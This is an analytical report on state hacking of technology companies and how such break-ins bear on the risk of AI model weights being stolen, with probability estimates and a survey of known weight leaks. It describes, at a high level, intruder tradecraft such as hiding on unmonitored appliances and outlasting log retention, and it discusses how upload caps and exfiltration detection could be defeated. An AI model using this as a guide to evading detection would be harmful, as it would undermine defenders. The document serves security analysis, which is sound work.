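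Microsoft learned of the problem from the State Department on 16 June. It first assumed the hackers had stolen passwords or infected devices, and took ten days to realise they were making their own passes. Microsoft told the public on 11 July, 57 days after the first known access.

The investigators were lucky in two respects. Microsoft believes that an earlier disruption of the group's servers had forced the group to use a simpler network, which was easier to identify. The key was also so old that Microsoft no longer signed anything with it, so every pass bearing its signature had to be a forgery, which helped Microsoft work out who the victims were. With a key in daily use, investigators would have had to separate the forged passes from a huge number of genuine ones.

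### What the inquiry could not establish

Nobody outside the group knows how or when it got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including an insider who stole the key when it was created and a quantum computer able to break its encryption. Nine months after the discovery, Microsoft had confirmed none of them and did not have the logs to settle the question.

In September 2023, Microsoft published what it called the most probable explanation of how the hackers got the key. It said the signing system had crashed in 2021 and the key had ended up in a crash dump, a file that records a computer's memory when something fails. Staff had then moved the file to a less protected network, where the hackers could reach it. Microsoft soon realised that it had never found a crash dump containing the key, but it corrected the post only in March 2024, after the Cyber Safety Review Board had asked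 about it repeatedly. Without the board's inquiry, outsiders might still believe the original explanation. No official inquiry has checked OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of their own break-ins.

Storm-0558 had certainly been in Microsoft's network before. In 2020, Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks and gave one of Affirmed's engineers access to the corporate network, without noticing that the group had already compromised the engineer's device. Between April and August 2021, the hackers posed as the engineer and read documents about how Microsoft manages identities. Microsoft suspects that this break-in is connected to the theft of the key, because it knows of no other by the group, but it has no direct evidence.

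The inquiry also could not rule out that the group had taken other keys, or determine when the group learned that the consumer key worked on organisations' mailboxes. The standard logs went back only 30 days, so the group may have had access to mailboxes before 15 May, the start date Microsoft published.

As a result, the case has two dwell times (the time between an intruder's entry and discovery). Storm-0558 had been reading mailboxes for about a month when the State Department noticed. It had held the key for between a few weeks and seven years, or about two years if Microsoft's suspicion is right.

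The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". An inquiry into a disaster will always find mistakes, and companies that escaped may have made similar ones. The Board partly avoided this problem by interviewing other large cloud providers, which had controls that Microsoft lacked. But those providers were describing their own security, and nobody had tested it in the same way.

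Google has since linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group behind Operation Aurora and the RSA theft. In those earlier attacks, the group looked for the source code of login systems, the engineers who wrote it, and the places where companies kept their keys. If the link is right, the group had been targeting login systems and keys for well over a decade.

### A test account at Microsoft

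In late November 2023, three months after the Board's inquiry began, another state-linked group, Midnight Blizzard, broke into Microsoft. The group is linked to the SVR, which the US government also blamed for the SolarWinds operation. According to Microsoft, the group tried common passwords on many accounts until one worked. That account belonged to an old test environment and had no second login check. An application in the test environment had extensive permissions in Microsoft's corporate network, which let the hackers into that network.

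The Midnight Blizzard hackers read the emails of senior Microsoft executives and of legal and security staff, apparently looking first for what the company knew about them. Microsoft noticed the break-in on 12 January 2024, about seven weeks after it happened, and announced it a week later. In March it added that the hackers had also reached some of its source code and internal systems.

An amateur could guess passwords. The group showed its skill mainly afterwards, when it got from a neglected account into the mailboxes of Microsoft's leadership.

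### NXP and F5

The Dutch newspaper NRC reported in November 2023 that a hacking group called Chimera, which researchers link to China, was in the network of the Dutch chipmaker NXP from late 2017 to early 2020. The group used passwords that had leaked from other services, guessed others, and got around the second login check by changing the phone numbers on accounts. It came back every few weeks to look for new data, including chip designs. NXP discovered the group only after a break-in at the airline Transavia, where investigators found traces leading to the chipmaker. NXP did not consider the damage material, and the public found out nearly four years after the intrusion ended.

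F5, an American company, makes BIG-IP, equipment and software that direct and protect internet traffic for many large organisations. Hackers stole some of its source code and details of flaws that F5 was still working to fix. Insurance Journal (2025), citing people whom F5 had briefed, reports that the hackers got in during late 2023 through F5's own software, which the company had left vulnerable and exposed to the internet. F5's staff had apparently not followed the security advice the company gives its customers. The hackers moved to the servers that ran F5's virtual machines and then did almost nothing for more than a year. One of the people briefed said intruders typically wait like this until a company deletes its old logs.

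F5 learned of the break-in on 9 August 2025 and announced it on 15 October. The US Justice Department had allowed the delay, according to CyberScoop. Anonymous sources blamed Chinese state-backed hackers. A Chinese official called the accusation groundless, and F5 did not name a country.

F5's security chief admitted in *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025) that the company's controls had been "uneven". He also said that F5 had found no sign that the hackers had altered its source code, and that two outside security firms had reviewed the evidence and agreed. Altered code could have let the hackers reach F5's customers through its software updates, as happened with SolarWinds.

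### BRICKSTORM and the missing logs

The malware in F5's network was reportedly BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that Google's investigators had described a few weeks before F5's announcement. Their report, *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025), covered break-ins at American law firms, software providers, outsourcing companies and technology firms, and attributed them to suspected China-linked groups. The intruders went undetected for an average of 393 days.

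They did this mostly by working from devices that security software didn't monitor. Such software runs on laptops and ordinary servers, but usually not on firewalls and other network appliances, and many companies don't have a complete list of their appliances. The hackers installed BRICKSTORM on these appliances, collected passwords, and moved on to the systems that manage a company's virtual machines. In at least two cases, they copied a virtual server that held passwords or login data and read the files from the copy without switching it on, so its security software never ran. They deleted the copies soon afterwards.

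In one case, after the victim had begun investigating, the hackers installed a new backdoor and set it to stay silent for months. Yoder and colleagues often could not tell how the intruders first got in, because they had been inside for longer than the victims kept their logs.

A simple model suggests how often logs might expire before a company catches an intruder. Suppose an intruder is equally likely to be caught on any given day and goes undetected for 393 days on average. A company that keeps logs for T days then has a chance of 1 − e^(−T/393) of still having a record of the break-in when it catches the intruder. The chance is about 7 per cent with 30 days of logs, 37 per cent with six months and 60 per cent with a year. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud providers keep logs for at least six months, which on this model would usually not be enough. The chances would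 be lower still against intruders who wait for logs to expire.

The 393-day average covers only intrusions that were discovered. It leaves out hackers who are still inside, who have probably been there longer than most. But a few very long cases could have raised the average, so a typical victim may have caught its intruders sooner.

### The tapped links between data centres

American and British intelligence agencies have also targeted leading technology firms. In October 2013, The Washington Post reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). They described a programme called MUSCULAR, in which the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, tapped the links between Google's data centres around the world, and between Yahoo's. According to one document from January 2013, the NSA had collected more than 181 million new records in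 the previous 30 days.

Google already encrypted users' connections to services such as Gmail, but both Google and Yahoo sent much of the traffic between their own data centres unencrypted over private links. The agencies apparently copied it outside the United States with a telecommunications company's help. They did not need malware or a stolen password, and neither Google nor Yahoo would have found anything unusual in its login records. The NSA disputed parts of the reporting and said it was interested only in legitimate foreign targets. Google, which said it had not known about the copying, sped up work it had already started on encrypting the links.

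The public knows about MUSCULAR only because of the leak. Intelligence agencies in the countries where most frontier developers are based can thus spy without leaving evidence for the victim to find. Other capable states can presumably sometimes do the same.

### Dwell times and disclosure lags

The disclosure lag in the table is the time between the break-in and the public learning of it. The SolarWinds operation has two rows because it had several victims.

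| Case | Entry point | Asset reached | Dwell time | Who discovered it | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2009 | Unknown browser flaw | Intellectual property | Up to about 6 months | Google | Up to about 7 months |
| RSA, 2011 | Phishing email with an unknown Flash flaw | Keys behind login codes | Under 2 weeks | RSA | About 2 weeks |
| Google and Yahoo, reported 2013 | Tapped links between data centres | Users' data in transit | Unknown | A leaker | At least 10 months |
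| NXP, 2017–20 | Leaked and guessed passwords | Chip designs | More than 2 years | Investigators of another break-in | About 6 years |
| SolarWinds, 2019–20 | Not established | The process that builds its software | About 15 months | FireEye, a customer | About 15 months |
| FireEye and Microsoft, 2020 | Infected SolarWinds update | Security-testing tools; parts of Microsoft's source code | Up to about 9 months | FireEye; then Microsoft | Up to about 9 months |
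| Microsoft signing key, 2023 | Unknown | Almost any Exchange Online mailbox | About 1 month in mailboxes; unknown for the key | The State Department, a customer | About 8 weeks for mailboxes; unknown for the key |
| Microsoft, 2023–24 | Guessed password on an old test account | Executives' email, source code | About 7 weeks | Microsoft | About 8 weeks; 15 for source code |
| F5, 2023–25 | Its own exposed software, reportedly | Source code, details of unfixed flaws | About 20 months, reportedly | Not public | About 22 months |

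The intrusions went undetected for anywhere from under two weeks to more than two years. Outsiders uncovered four of the eight cases: SolarWinds, the signing key, NXP and the tapped links. All of these except the signing key lasted longer than the intrusions that victims are known to have found themselves. This is partly to be expected, since an intrusion that a company misses continues until someone else notices it. It also means that companies' own monitoring is a poor guide to how many break-ins are still going on.

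### Old systems, source code and keys

Neglect played a large part in the more recent break-ins. Microsoft had a key it should have retired, a test account without a second login check, and an infected device from a company it had acquired. F5 had left its own product exposed. The attackers who broke into Google and RSA used previously unknown software flaws, but a state doesn't need such a flaw if it can get in through an old system.

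Large companies find it hard to secure every system because they have so many. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 1,000 old or rarely used systems, each with a 99.5 per cent chance of being secure. If the systems are independent, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − 0.995^1000, or more than 99 per cent. An attacker only has to find one open system, although it may not give access to anything else if the company has isolated it properly. The test account at Microsoft was so damaging because its permissions connected it to the corporate network.

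Once inside, the hackers often looked for things that would help them break in somewhere else. Source code makes it easier to find flaws in a product, and keys let an intruder pose as a legitimate user. RSA's keys were useful for attacking its customers, and SolarWinds was a valuable target because of who installed its software. Yoder and colleagues think BRICKSTORM's victims were attractive for the same reasons. They describe intruders downloading whole code repositories and reading the email of developers and system administrators. NXP's chip designs are the clearest exception, because they are valuable in themselves, as model weights would be.

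If the attributions are right, two sets of hackers account for five of the eight cases: the Chinese group linked to the Google, RSA and signing-key cases, and the Russian service behind SolarWinds and Midnight Blizzard. Both breached Microsoft. The eight cases are therefore not independent tests of how well technology firms resist states. Most of them show what unusually persistent groups can do against companies they particularly want to enter.

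### Cases from 2026

Two break-ins reported in 2026 fit parts of this pattern but are less well documented. *Jade Sleet Linked to Indian IT Provider Breach* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how Jade Sleet, a group that researchers link to North Korea, got into an Indian IT services company through an engineer's MacBook. In November, the German software company SAP confirmed suspicious activity on GitHub, the service where it stores code. Hackers had reportedly used employees' stolen access tokens to copy and alter source code, according to *SAP Confirms Cyberattack, Source Code Reportedly Compromised* (Kovacs, 2026). Alterations would be especially worrying, given what happened at SolarWinds. The attackers are unknown, according to *SAP investigates suspected attack impacting source code* (Jones, 2026), so this cannot yet count as a state operation.

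The security company CrowdStrike reported in June that foreign governments and criminals targeted technology more than any other industry in the year to March 2026. AsiaOne's *Chinese hackers pose biggest espionage threat to tech firms, CrowdStrike says* quotes a CrowdStrike executive saying that the threat extends to major AI developers. CrowdStrike named no victims, and it sells protection against such attacks. It also described North Koreans who use false identities to get remote jobs at technology companies. Most of their pay goes to the government in Pyongyang, and their jobs give it inside access to the companies.

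The list of known break-ins from 2026 will probably grow. If intruders still go unnoticed for about a year on average, companies won't discover many of the break-ins that began in 2026 until 2027 or later.

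## How far do those break-ins predict breaches of AI developers?

States have broken into Google and Microsoft, but the eight cases don't show how likely it is that a state could break into OpenAI or Anthropic. Each case was included only because a break-in became public, so the rate of break-ins among them is necessarily 100 per cent. A useful estimate also has to include large technology companies with no known breach.

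### Choosing the firms first

To avoid this problem, researchers can choose firms by a rule that ignores break-ins and define what counts as an event before they start counting. The result can serve as a prior, the probability someone gives a claim before considering the evidence in question.

For example, the list could be the ten largest US technology companies by market value on 1 January 2009, followed for fifteen years, which makes 150 firm-years. An event could be any state-attributed operation that took non-public data from one of them. Some cases would still be hard to count. Storm-0558 was in Microsoft's network in 2021 and in its customers' mailboxes in 2023, which could be one event or two. Some people would leave the tapping of Google's links out of a count of threats to American firms because the American government was involved. Whoever does the count should settle such questions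 before seeing the total.

The choice of comparison group, or reference class, probably matters more than these details. Frontier developers resemble large technology companies in some ways, and start-ups, chip designers or defence contractors in others. The choice can greatly change the base rate, as happened in a forecasting workshop on whether the US government would lead development of an advanced AI system. To help participants, *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* sorted 35 past American innovations into five classes. The government had led 23 per cent of the projects in one class (earlier AI developments) and 78 per cent in another (megaprojects).

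### A worked illustration

Of the victims, only Google and Microsoft were among the ten largest companies in 2009. That leaves five events: the 2009 theft from Google, the tapping of Google's links, and three operations against Microsoft. What follows is an illustration, not a finding, because it relies on cases already known rather than a search of all ten companies' records.

Five events in 150 firm-years is one per 30 firm-years. Four AI developers over three years make 12 firm-years, so at that rate we would expect 12/30, or 0.4, events. If events happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33 per cent.

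That figure covers only events that become known. If only 30 per cent do, the true rate is one per 9 firm-years, the expected number of events rises to 1.33, and the chance of at least one is 74 per cent. The 30 per cent is invented, and the answer depends heavily on it.

The 33 per cent estimate is also uncertain because it rests on only five events. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the expected number of events is 1.6 to 11.7, which gives a chance of between 12 and 61 per cent. Starting the count in 2009, the year of the first case, may also bias the estimate. Starting a year later leaves four events in 140 firm-years and a chance of 29 per cent, so the starting date matters less than the small number of events.

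A more serious problem is that all five events happened at two of the ten companies. If AI developers suffer such events as often as Microsoft, which had three in fifteen years, the 33 per cent estimate rises to 91 per cent. If they are more like the other eight companies, and a proper search found just one event among those, the estimate falls to about 10 per cent. The search might well find more, since Google said that Operation Aurora had targeted at least twenty other large companies. The average for the whole list may therefore fit hardly any real company, and the estimate depends largely on whether states treat AI developers as they treated Microsoft.

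### Source code and email are not the weights

One objection to predicting from these break-ins is that most of the intruders did not reach the asset their victim guarded best. Many employees need email and source code every day, so a company cannot tightly restrict access to them. An intruder could steal both from an AI developer without getting its model weights.

If an event counts only when the intruders got something that the company guarded about as closely as a developer guards its weights, the theft of Microsoft's signing key probably counts. Microsoft had neglected the key, but the theft probably still counts because the key could open almost any Exchange Online mailbox. Google's loss of intellectual property in 2009 might count too. The tapping of Google's links does not, because Google had left much of that traffic unencrypted.

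| What counts as an event | Known events in 150 firm-years | Chance of at least one at four developers in three years | The same, if only 30% of events become known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of any non-public data | 5 | 33% | 74% |
| Theft of a closely guarded asset, including Google's in 2009 | 2 | 15% | 41% |
| Theft of a closely guarded asset, signing key only | 1 | 8% | 23% |

The objection is a good one, and it cuts the estimate by more than half. But under the stricter definition, the share of thefts that become known may be lower than the 30 per cent assumed in the last column, since states have most reason to hide their most valuable thefts. If only one such theft in ten becomes known, the estimate from the single event in the bottom row is 55 per cent.

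Attackers also stole RSA's login keys and NXP's chip designs, which were closely guarded too. Neither company was on the list, so these thefts can't be included in the count, but they show that the theft of the signing key was not an isolated case.

### Why AI developers might be easier targets

Most frontier developers are much younger than Microsoft and Google, which had decades to build their defences. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, judged that leading US developers had "startup-level security not long ago". He assumed that about 1,000 employees of such a company could interact with model weights in their daily research, and he put OpenAI and Anthropic below the level needed to defend against insiders and criminal groups. He thought Google might be one level higher. These are an outsider's estimates from late 2024 and early 2025, partly informed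 by anonymous polls at security workshops.

Young companies have one advantage, because neglected old systems explain several of the break-ins at older firms. A company founded in 2021, for example, has no keys of its own from 2016 that it could have forgotten to retire. But fast growth reduces this advantage, because every new office, supplier and hurried test system may later be neglected.

Most developers also need more computers than they own, so they keep their weights in other companies' data centres. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online post, argues that Anthropic promised in its safety policy to withstand corporate espionage teams at the companies that host its weights, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and that it probably can't. Anthropic's deputy security chief responded to the post, and the accusation remains an outsider's inference.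 Even if it is wrong, each host is another company a state could break into, and states have already broken into two of those three. Developers that share a host also share its weaknesses, so one break-in could expose several of them, and the risks to the four developers are not really independent.

Two further reasons concern the attackers. States may want a frontier model more than they wanted most of what they took from technology firms. If so, they would send better teams and try more often. Attackers also have better tools than they had for most of the period from 2009 to 2023. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which the leading developers belong, reports that AI agents can now carry out complex cyber tasks on their own and find new software flaws. It describes this as the continuation of a long trend, not a sudden jump. Defenders can use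 the same agents to find and fix flaws first, so the net effect on break-ins is unclear, but a company that is slow to install fixes will probably be worse off.

It seems right to raise the estimate for these reasons, perhaps by a factor of two or three. No data support a particular factor.

### Why weights are harder to steal than a key

The main reason to lower the estimate is the size of the models. One with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Copying it out takes about 44 hours at 100 megabits a second, or 200 days if the developer caps outgoing data at 10 gigabytes a day. A signing key fits in about 2 kilobytes, so no workable cap would noticeably delay its theft.

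| What the thief takes | Size | At 100 megabits a second | Under a cap of 10 gigabytes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signing key | About 2 kilobytes | Under a thousandth of a second | About a fiftieth of a second |
| Linwei Ding's 14,000 pages | About 1.4 gigabytes | About 2 minutes | About 3½ hours |
| Weights, a trillion parameters at 2 bytes | 2 terabytes | 44 hours | 200 days |
| The same weights, compressed to 4 bits each | 500 gigabytes | 11 hours | 50 days |
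| A tenth of the full size | 200 gigabytes | 4½ hours | 20 days |

The last two rows account for the possibility that a thief may not need the whole file. RAND advises developers to assume that thieves will take 4-bit copies, which still perform decently, and notes that even part of a model might be dangerous. It suggests setting limits as if the weights were a tenth of their real size or less. At a tenth, the 200 days become 20.

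Training methods are closer in size to the key than to the weights. Dean compares about 1 kilobyte of valuable secrets a month with 2 terabytes of weights. He puts the difference at around a million times, but the ratio of his figures is about two billion.

Weights are also easier to protect than source code because hardly anybody needs to read them. Most people who use a model only send it text and get text back. RAND therefore recommends keeping weights in a small number of central places and letting staff reach them only through software that makes copying difficult. Where researchers need more freedom, it suggests limiting total output to less than 1 per cent of the weights' size per year. Many tools for debugging and studying models don't fit these rules because they give users full access.

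A developer can cap a storage server's outgoing data at 10 gigabytes a day, but servers that answer customers have to send out much more. Their normal traffic is often hundreds of gigabytes a day, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025). At 1,000 gigabytes a day, a thief who controlled all the traffic could remove a 1-terabyte model in about a day. The developer could divide the traffic among many sites with a low cap at each, but it would then have more copies of the weights to guard, often in other companies' buildings.

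One proposed defence is to shrink the legitimate traffic. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* suggests having a weaker model, whose theft the developer could tolerate, predict the stronger model's answers, so that only the corrections have to leave the protected servers. In the optimistic case, each token would need a tenth of a bit. A future model could then write a short book for every person on Earth while sending out only a tenth as much data as its weights contain. A small experiment achieved less than 1 bit per token but suggested that reaching a tenth of a bit would need further measures. The author, who says he is not a security expert, gave the scheme a 25 per cent chance of cheaply forcing thieves to enter the building, and a 60 per cent chance of being useful even without such a guarantee.

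Another defence is to check outgoing traffic for hidden data. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that their method would make the one-day theft take more than 200 days. A follow-up paper, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), describes a better alarm that will still miss some slow leaks. Those leaks may be too slow to steal weights in bulk but fast enough to steal small secrets. The tests in both papers used models far smaller than the leading ones, and both papers have a co-author at Anthropic.

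Anthropic has partly adopted the idea. In *Activating ASL3 Protections*, from May 2025, it announced "preliminary" limits on data leaving the systems that hold its weights. It expected the limits to become low enough over time that stealing the weights before someone noticed would be very difficult, which implies that they weren't low enough yet. It also said that its security controls were aimed mainly at attackers other than states. The experts RAND consulted were sharply divided on such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to normal work.

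If a developer caught intruders at the same rate as BRICKSTORM's victims, who took 393 days on average, a thief would have about a 60 per cent chance (e^(−200/393)) of going undetected for 200 days and about a 95 per cent chance of going undetected for 20 days. A cap is therefore a weak defence for a developer that detects intruders no faster than those victims did. It is useful mainly because it forces the thief to do something conspicuous for months, such as using the whole allowance every day, though this helps only if someone is watching the traffic. The model may also be out of date before the last piece arrives.

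### From the illustration to a prior

These adjustments can be combined by multiplying rates. In the illustration, the expected number of break-ins, known and unknown, at four developers over three years is 1.33. Doubling that to account for the developers' youth, their suppliers and better-equipped attackers gives about 2.7. If one break-in in twenty ends in theft of the weights, the chance of at least one theft is about 12 per cent. If one in four does, it is about 49 per cent. This fraction is the least certain number in the calculation, and it can't be estimated from the old cases because none of the victims was guarding a comparable file. The absence of any known theft should lower whichever estimate one starts from, and should lower it more if a theft would be likely to come to light.

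Existing forecasts are mostly higher. In December 2024, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier AI lab…* put the chance of a theft or leak before 2030 at 65 per cent. If the risk is constant over time, that is about 47 per cent over three years, near the top of the range above. But only six people had made a forecast, and the question covers theft by anyone, including a disgruntled employee.

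In May 2026, Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of its models…* gave a 41 per cent chance that Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would disclose a theft of model weights by cyberattack before 2027. At the same rate, the chance of a disclosure within three years would be about 91 per cent, which is hard to believe because the victim would have to notice the theft and make it public. Manifold is a play-money market, and very little had been bet on this question. Two automated traders betting against it estimated the chance at about 18 and 25 per cent.

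Dean's workshop polls were more directly about states. Security professionals showed "strong consensus" that a state would steal a frontier US model before 2030, and in his scenario, China does so in early 2027. People who attend workshops on AI security probably worry about it more than their colleagues do, though they may also know more about it.

Forecasters have little record of predicting breaches of AI developers. In 2022, 57 forecasters gave a 1 per cent chance that the weights of Meta's OPT-175B would become public through a leak or hack within about eight months, according to Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022). The weights did not become public that way, but this is only slight evidence that 1 per cent was a better forecast than 20 per cent, because the outcome was only about 1.2 times as likely under the first forecast as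 under the second (0.99/0.8).

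## Is it true that no theft of frontier model weights is publicly known?

The claim is roughly right. People have gained access to AI model weights without permission in at least four publicly known cases, but none clearly involved a frontier model that its developer meant to keep on its own servers. Nobody has publicly blamed a state for any of them.

### Who says it, and in what words

Around the end of September 2026, Alper wrote for Reuters, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, that few cases are known in which malicious actors stole model weights. This cautious wording allows for some known thefts, and it covers all models and all thieves. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) is bolder, describing three incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic as intrusions in which nobody touched a model. Developers' own statements are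 usually narrower than either article's because each covers a single incident.

Alper was reporting on letters that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, sent to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI). Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get at the companies' model weights. He presumably had no such list, so even a well-placed member of Congress may know little more about such attempts than the public does.

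The answer depends on how we define the terms. RAND defines frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced models at the time of their development. By that definition, the theft of an old model still counts if the model was among the best when it was developed.

"Theft" is harder to define. Someone who legitimately receives a model and passes it on violates an agreement without breaking into anything. Such a leak matters to the developer, but it is weak evidence of whether the developer could keep out a state.

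A theft also needs more than a rumour to count as "publicly known". A reasonable standard is that the victim or a government has confirmed the theft, a court has established it, or outsiders can examine the stolen files.

### NovelAI, LLaMA and Mistral

NovelAI sells subscriptions to AI tools for writing stories and making pictures. On 6 October 2022, days after it launched its image generator, intruders broke into its GitHub account and other code repositories. The company announced the breach the next day. By then the image model and much of the software around it were spreading through file-sharing links posted on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Nobody has publicly identified the intruders. This was a theft, but NovelAI had built the model by further training Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone could already download.

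The weights of LLaMA, Meta's family of language models, leaked without a break-in. Meta announced the models on 24 February 2023 and sent the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. A week later, someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, and someone else proposed adding the link to Meta's GitHub page. The source was presumably a person with approved access, though Meta never publicly named anyone.

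Of these cases, LLaMA comes closest to contradicting the claim, because it was not far from the frontier. Meta reported that its largest version was competitive with Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Chinchilla, two of the strongest publicly described models at the time. But OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, which was clearly better, about six months before the leak. Whether LLaMA counts as a frontier model therefore depends on whether the comparison includes models that had not yet been announced.

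In late January 2024, an anonymous account posted a language model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of a paid model from the French developer Mistral. Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked the model. The leaked model was good but not a frontier one. Mensch described the files as a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had made by retraining Meta's openly available Llama 2.

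Meta and Mistral had both given out the weights themselves, so the leakers didn't have to defeat any limit on copying. Only the NovelAI theft required a break-in, and the intruders got into a small company's code repositories. None of these cases tested the defences that a frontier developer puts around its most valuable models.

All three leaks also became public because whoever took the files published them. Anybody could then download and run the weights, which removed any doubt that they had escaped. A state has no reason to publish stolen weights, since that would give its rivals the same model. These cases all involve takers who wanted to share a model, so they are of little help in estimating how many others kept one to themselves.

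### Unfinished weights at Fireworks AI

In the newest case, unlike the earlier ones, the victim disclosed the breach. Fireworks AI, an American company with more than 10,000 customers, runs AI models for other businesses and helps them train their own versions. On 9 November 2026 it gave details of two break-ins in October. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that the intruders accessed secrets, fragments of datasets and unfinished model weights belonging to a small number of customers. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, also mentions "partially created artificial intelligence models".

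Investigators blamed a well-known criminal group that was after money, Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. In the second break-in, on 24 October, the intruders went through a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' development machines. Fireworks noticed the same day, according to 杨. The business software company Notion, one of the affected customers, says Fireworks first told it about the incident on 2 November and warned it four days later that the intruders might have reached customer data.

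Fireworks' initial notice reported no evidence of access to models, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). That may well have been true of the first break-in, since the second came more than two weeks later. But anyone who read only the initial notice would have got the wrong idea, which is a reason to check for later corrections before citing a company's denial.

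The weights probably weren't frontier ones. Fireworks is known mainly for serving openly available models, so the unfinished weights were most likely from versions of those models that customers were adapting for their own use. The published accounts don't identify the customers, and they leave it unclear whether the criminals copied the weights or only had access to them.

Still, this is a recent example of criminals reaching weights on a commercial AI company's systems, and they did it through a supplier.

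### When officials talk about theft

American officials often accuse China of stealing AI models, but many of these accusations concern distillation. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* describes a bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, that would have the government identify organisations in China and Russia that improperly query American models and copy the results. The select committee on China also wanted the Commerce Department to "treat model extraction as industrial espionage". If it did, the government could penalise a company for AI espionage even if nobody had taken a file.

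Headlines make the confusion worse. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* mentions in its headline that the White House accused China of stealing from Anthropic, without making clear whether the accusation was of taking weights or of collecting answers through ordinary accounts.

A joint congressional report of November 2026 (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) has five main findings. One is that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities "extracted from American models", but none is that China stole weights. If the committees had evidence of a weight theft that they were free to publish, we would expect it to be among the main findings, so its absence slightly suggests that they had none. The report also has a classified annex, which the public can't read.

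No government seems to have publicly accused anyone of copying a frontier developer's weights by December 2026.

### The break-ins where nobody touched a model

Two of the three incidents in Infobae's summary were break-ins by security researchers, and the third was the alleged planting of a recording device at OpenAI. In July 2026, three researchers from Hacktron AI got into OpenAI in less than 72 hours. They started with a malicious image on its public developer forum and reached its internal code repository. They spent less than $3,000 on AI tools, and OpenAI paid them a $6,500 reward.

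In October, a start-up called Cathedral got into Anthropic in less than 12 hours through flaws in the sales and personnel software that Anthropic uses. Cathedral reached salaries, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic says that it cut off the access the same day and that Cathedral did not reach its code, its customers' conversations with Claude or its model weights.

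The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says its monitoring had already picked up some of the activity and that Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum, but it sells security services and so benefits commercially from an alarming result. Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, reviewed the findings for The Washington Post and thought Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better.

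These incidents add almost no support to the claim that nobody has stolen frontier model weights. As with most of the earlier break-ins, nothing in Infobae's account suggests that the intruders tried to reach the weights, so Infobae goes too far in concluding that the strong defences around the models withstood the incidents.

### Are stolen weights for sale?

There seems to be no good public evidence that stolen frontier weights are traded on hidden markets, though security vendors sometimes warn that they are. Good evidence would be a copy seized by the police, a developer's confirmation that the files on offer were its own, or a sample that an independent expert had tested.

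Even a convincing demonstration by a seller would prove little. A buyer could send test questions to the supposedly stolen model and compare its answers with those of the developer's own service, much as users did with the leaked Mistral model. But a seller with a stolen API key could secretly pass the questions on to the real service and return its answers, which would match even though the seller had no weights. The buyer would need the files themselves to confirm that the seller had the weights.

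A black market in access to models, by contrast, is well documented. Greig reports that Google's investigators found some criminal groups that specialise in breaking in and others that specialise in reselling access, which cost some victims more than $100,000 in a day. According to Infobae's article on the wave of attacks, the security company Wiz followed two stolen keys, both of which the thieves tested within half an hour. One key then received 14 to 120 requests a day until the fourth day, when about 800,000 arrived in 30 hours. The other appeared a week later in what looked like a reseller's pool and received about 1.7 million requests in 13 hours.

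Ordinary criminals have good reason to prefer stealing keys to stealing weights, because the victim then pays for the computing. A thief who runs stolen weights has to pay for it, and a 2-terabyte model needs about fifteen of Nvidia's H200 chips just to fit in memory. *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* suggests that selling public access to a stolen model might be profitable only if the model was unreleased and offered better value than anything on sale.

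Someone advertising a "stolen AI model" is therefore more likely to be offering a key, an imitation or nothing than real weights. A thief who had frontier weights might sell them privately to a single government, and that sale would not appear on any market that vendors watch. This possibility is a reason to be unsure, but it isn't evidence that such sales happen.

### The version that survives

| Version of the claim | Verdict | Why |
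|---|---|---|
| Nobody is known to have stolen any model's weights | False | Intruders took NovelAI's image model in 2022 |
| No frontier model's weights are known to have leaked | Doubtful | LLaMA was close to the best models described in public |
| Nobody is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a frontier model that its developer meant to keep on its own servers | Apparently true | No victim, government or court has confirmed such a theft, and no such files have appeared |
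| No state is publicly known to have stolen a developer's weights | Apparently true | Nobody has publicly attributed any of the known cases to a state |
| No state has stolen a frontier model's weights | Unknown | A thief who keeps the files private may leave nothing for the public to find |

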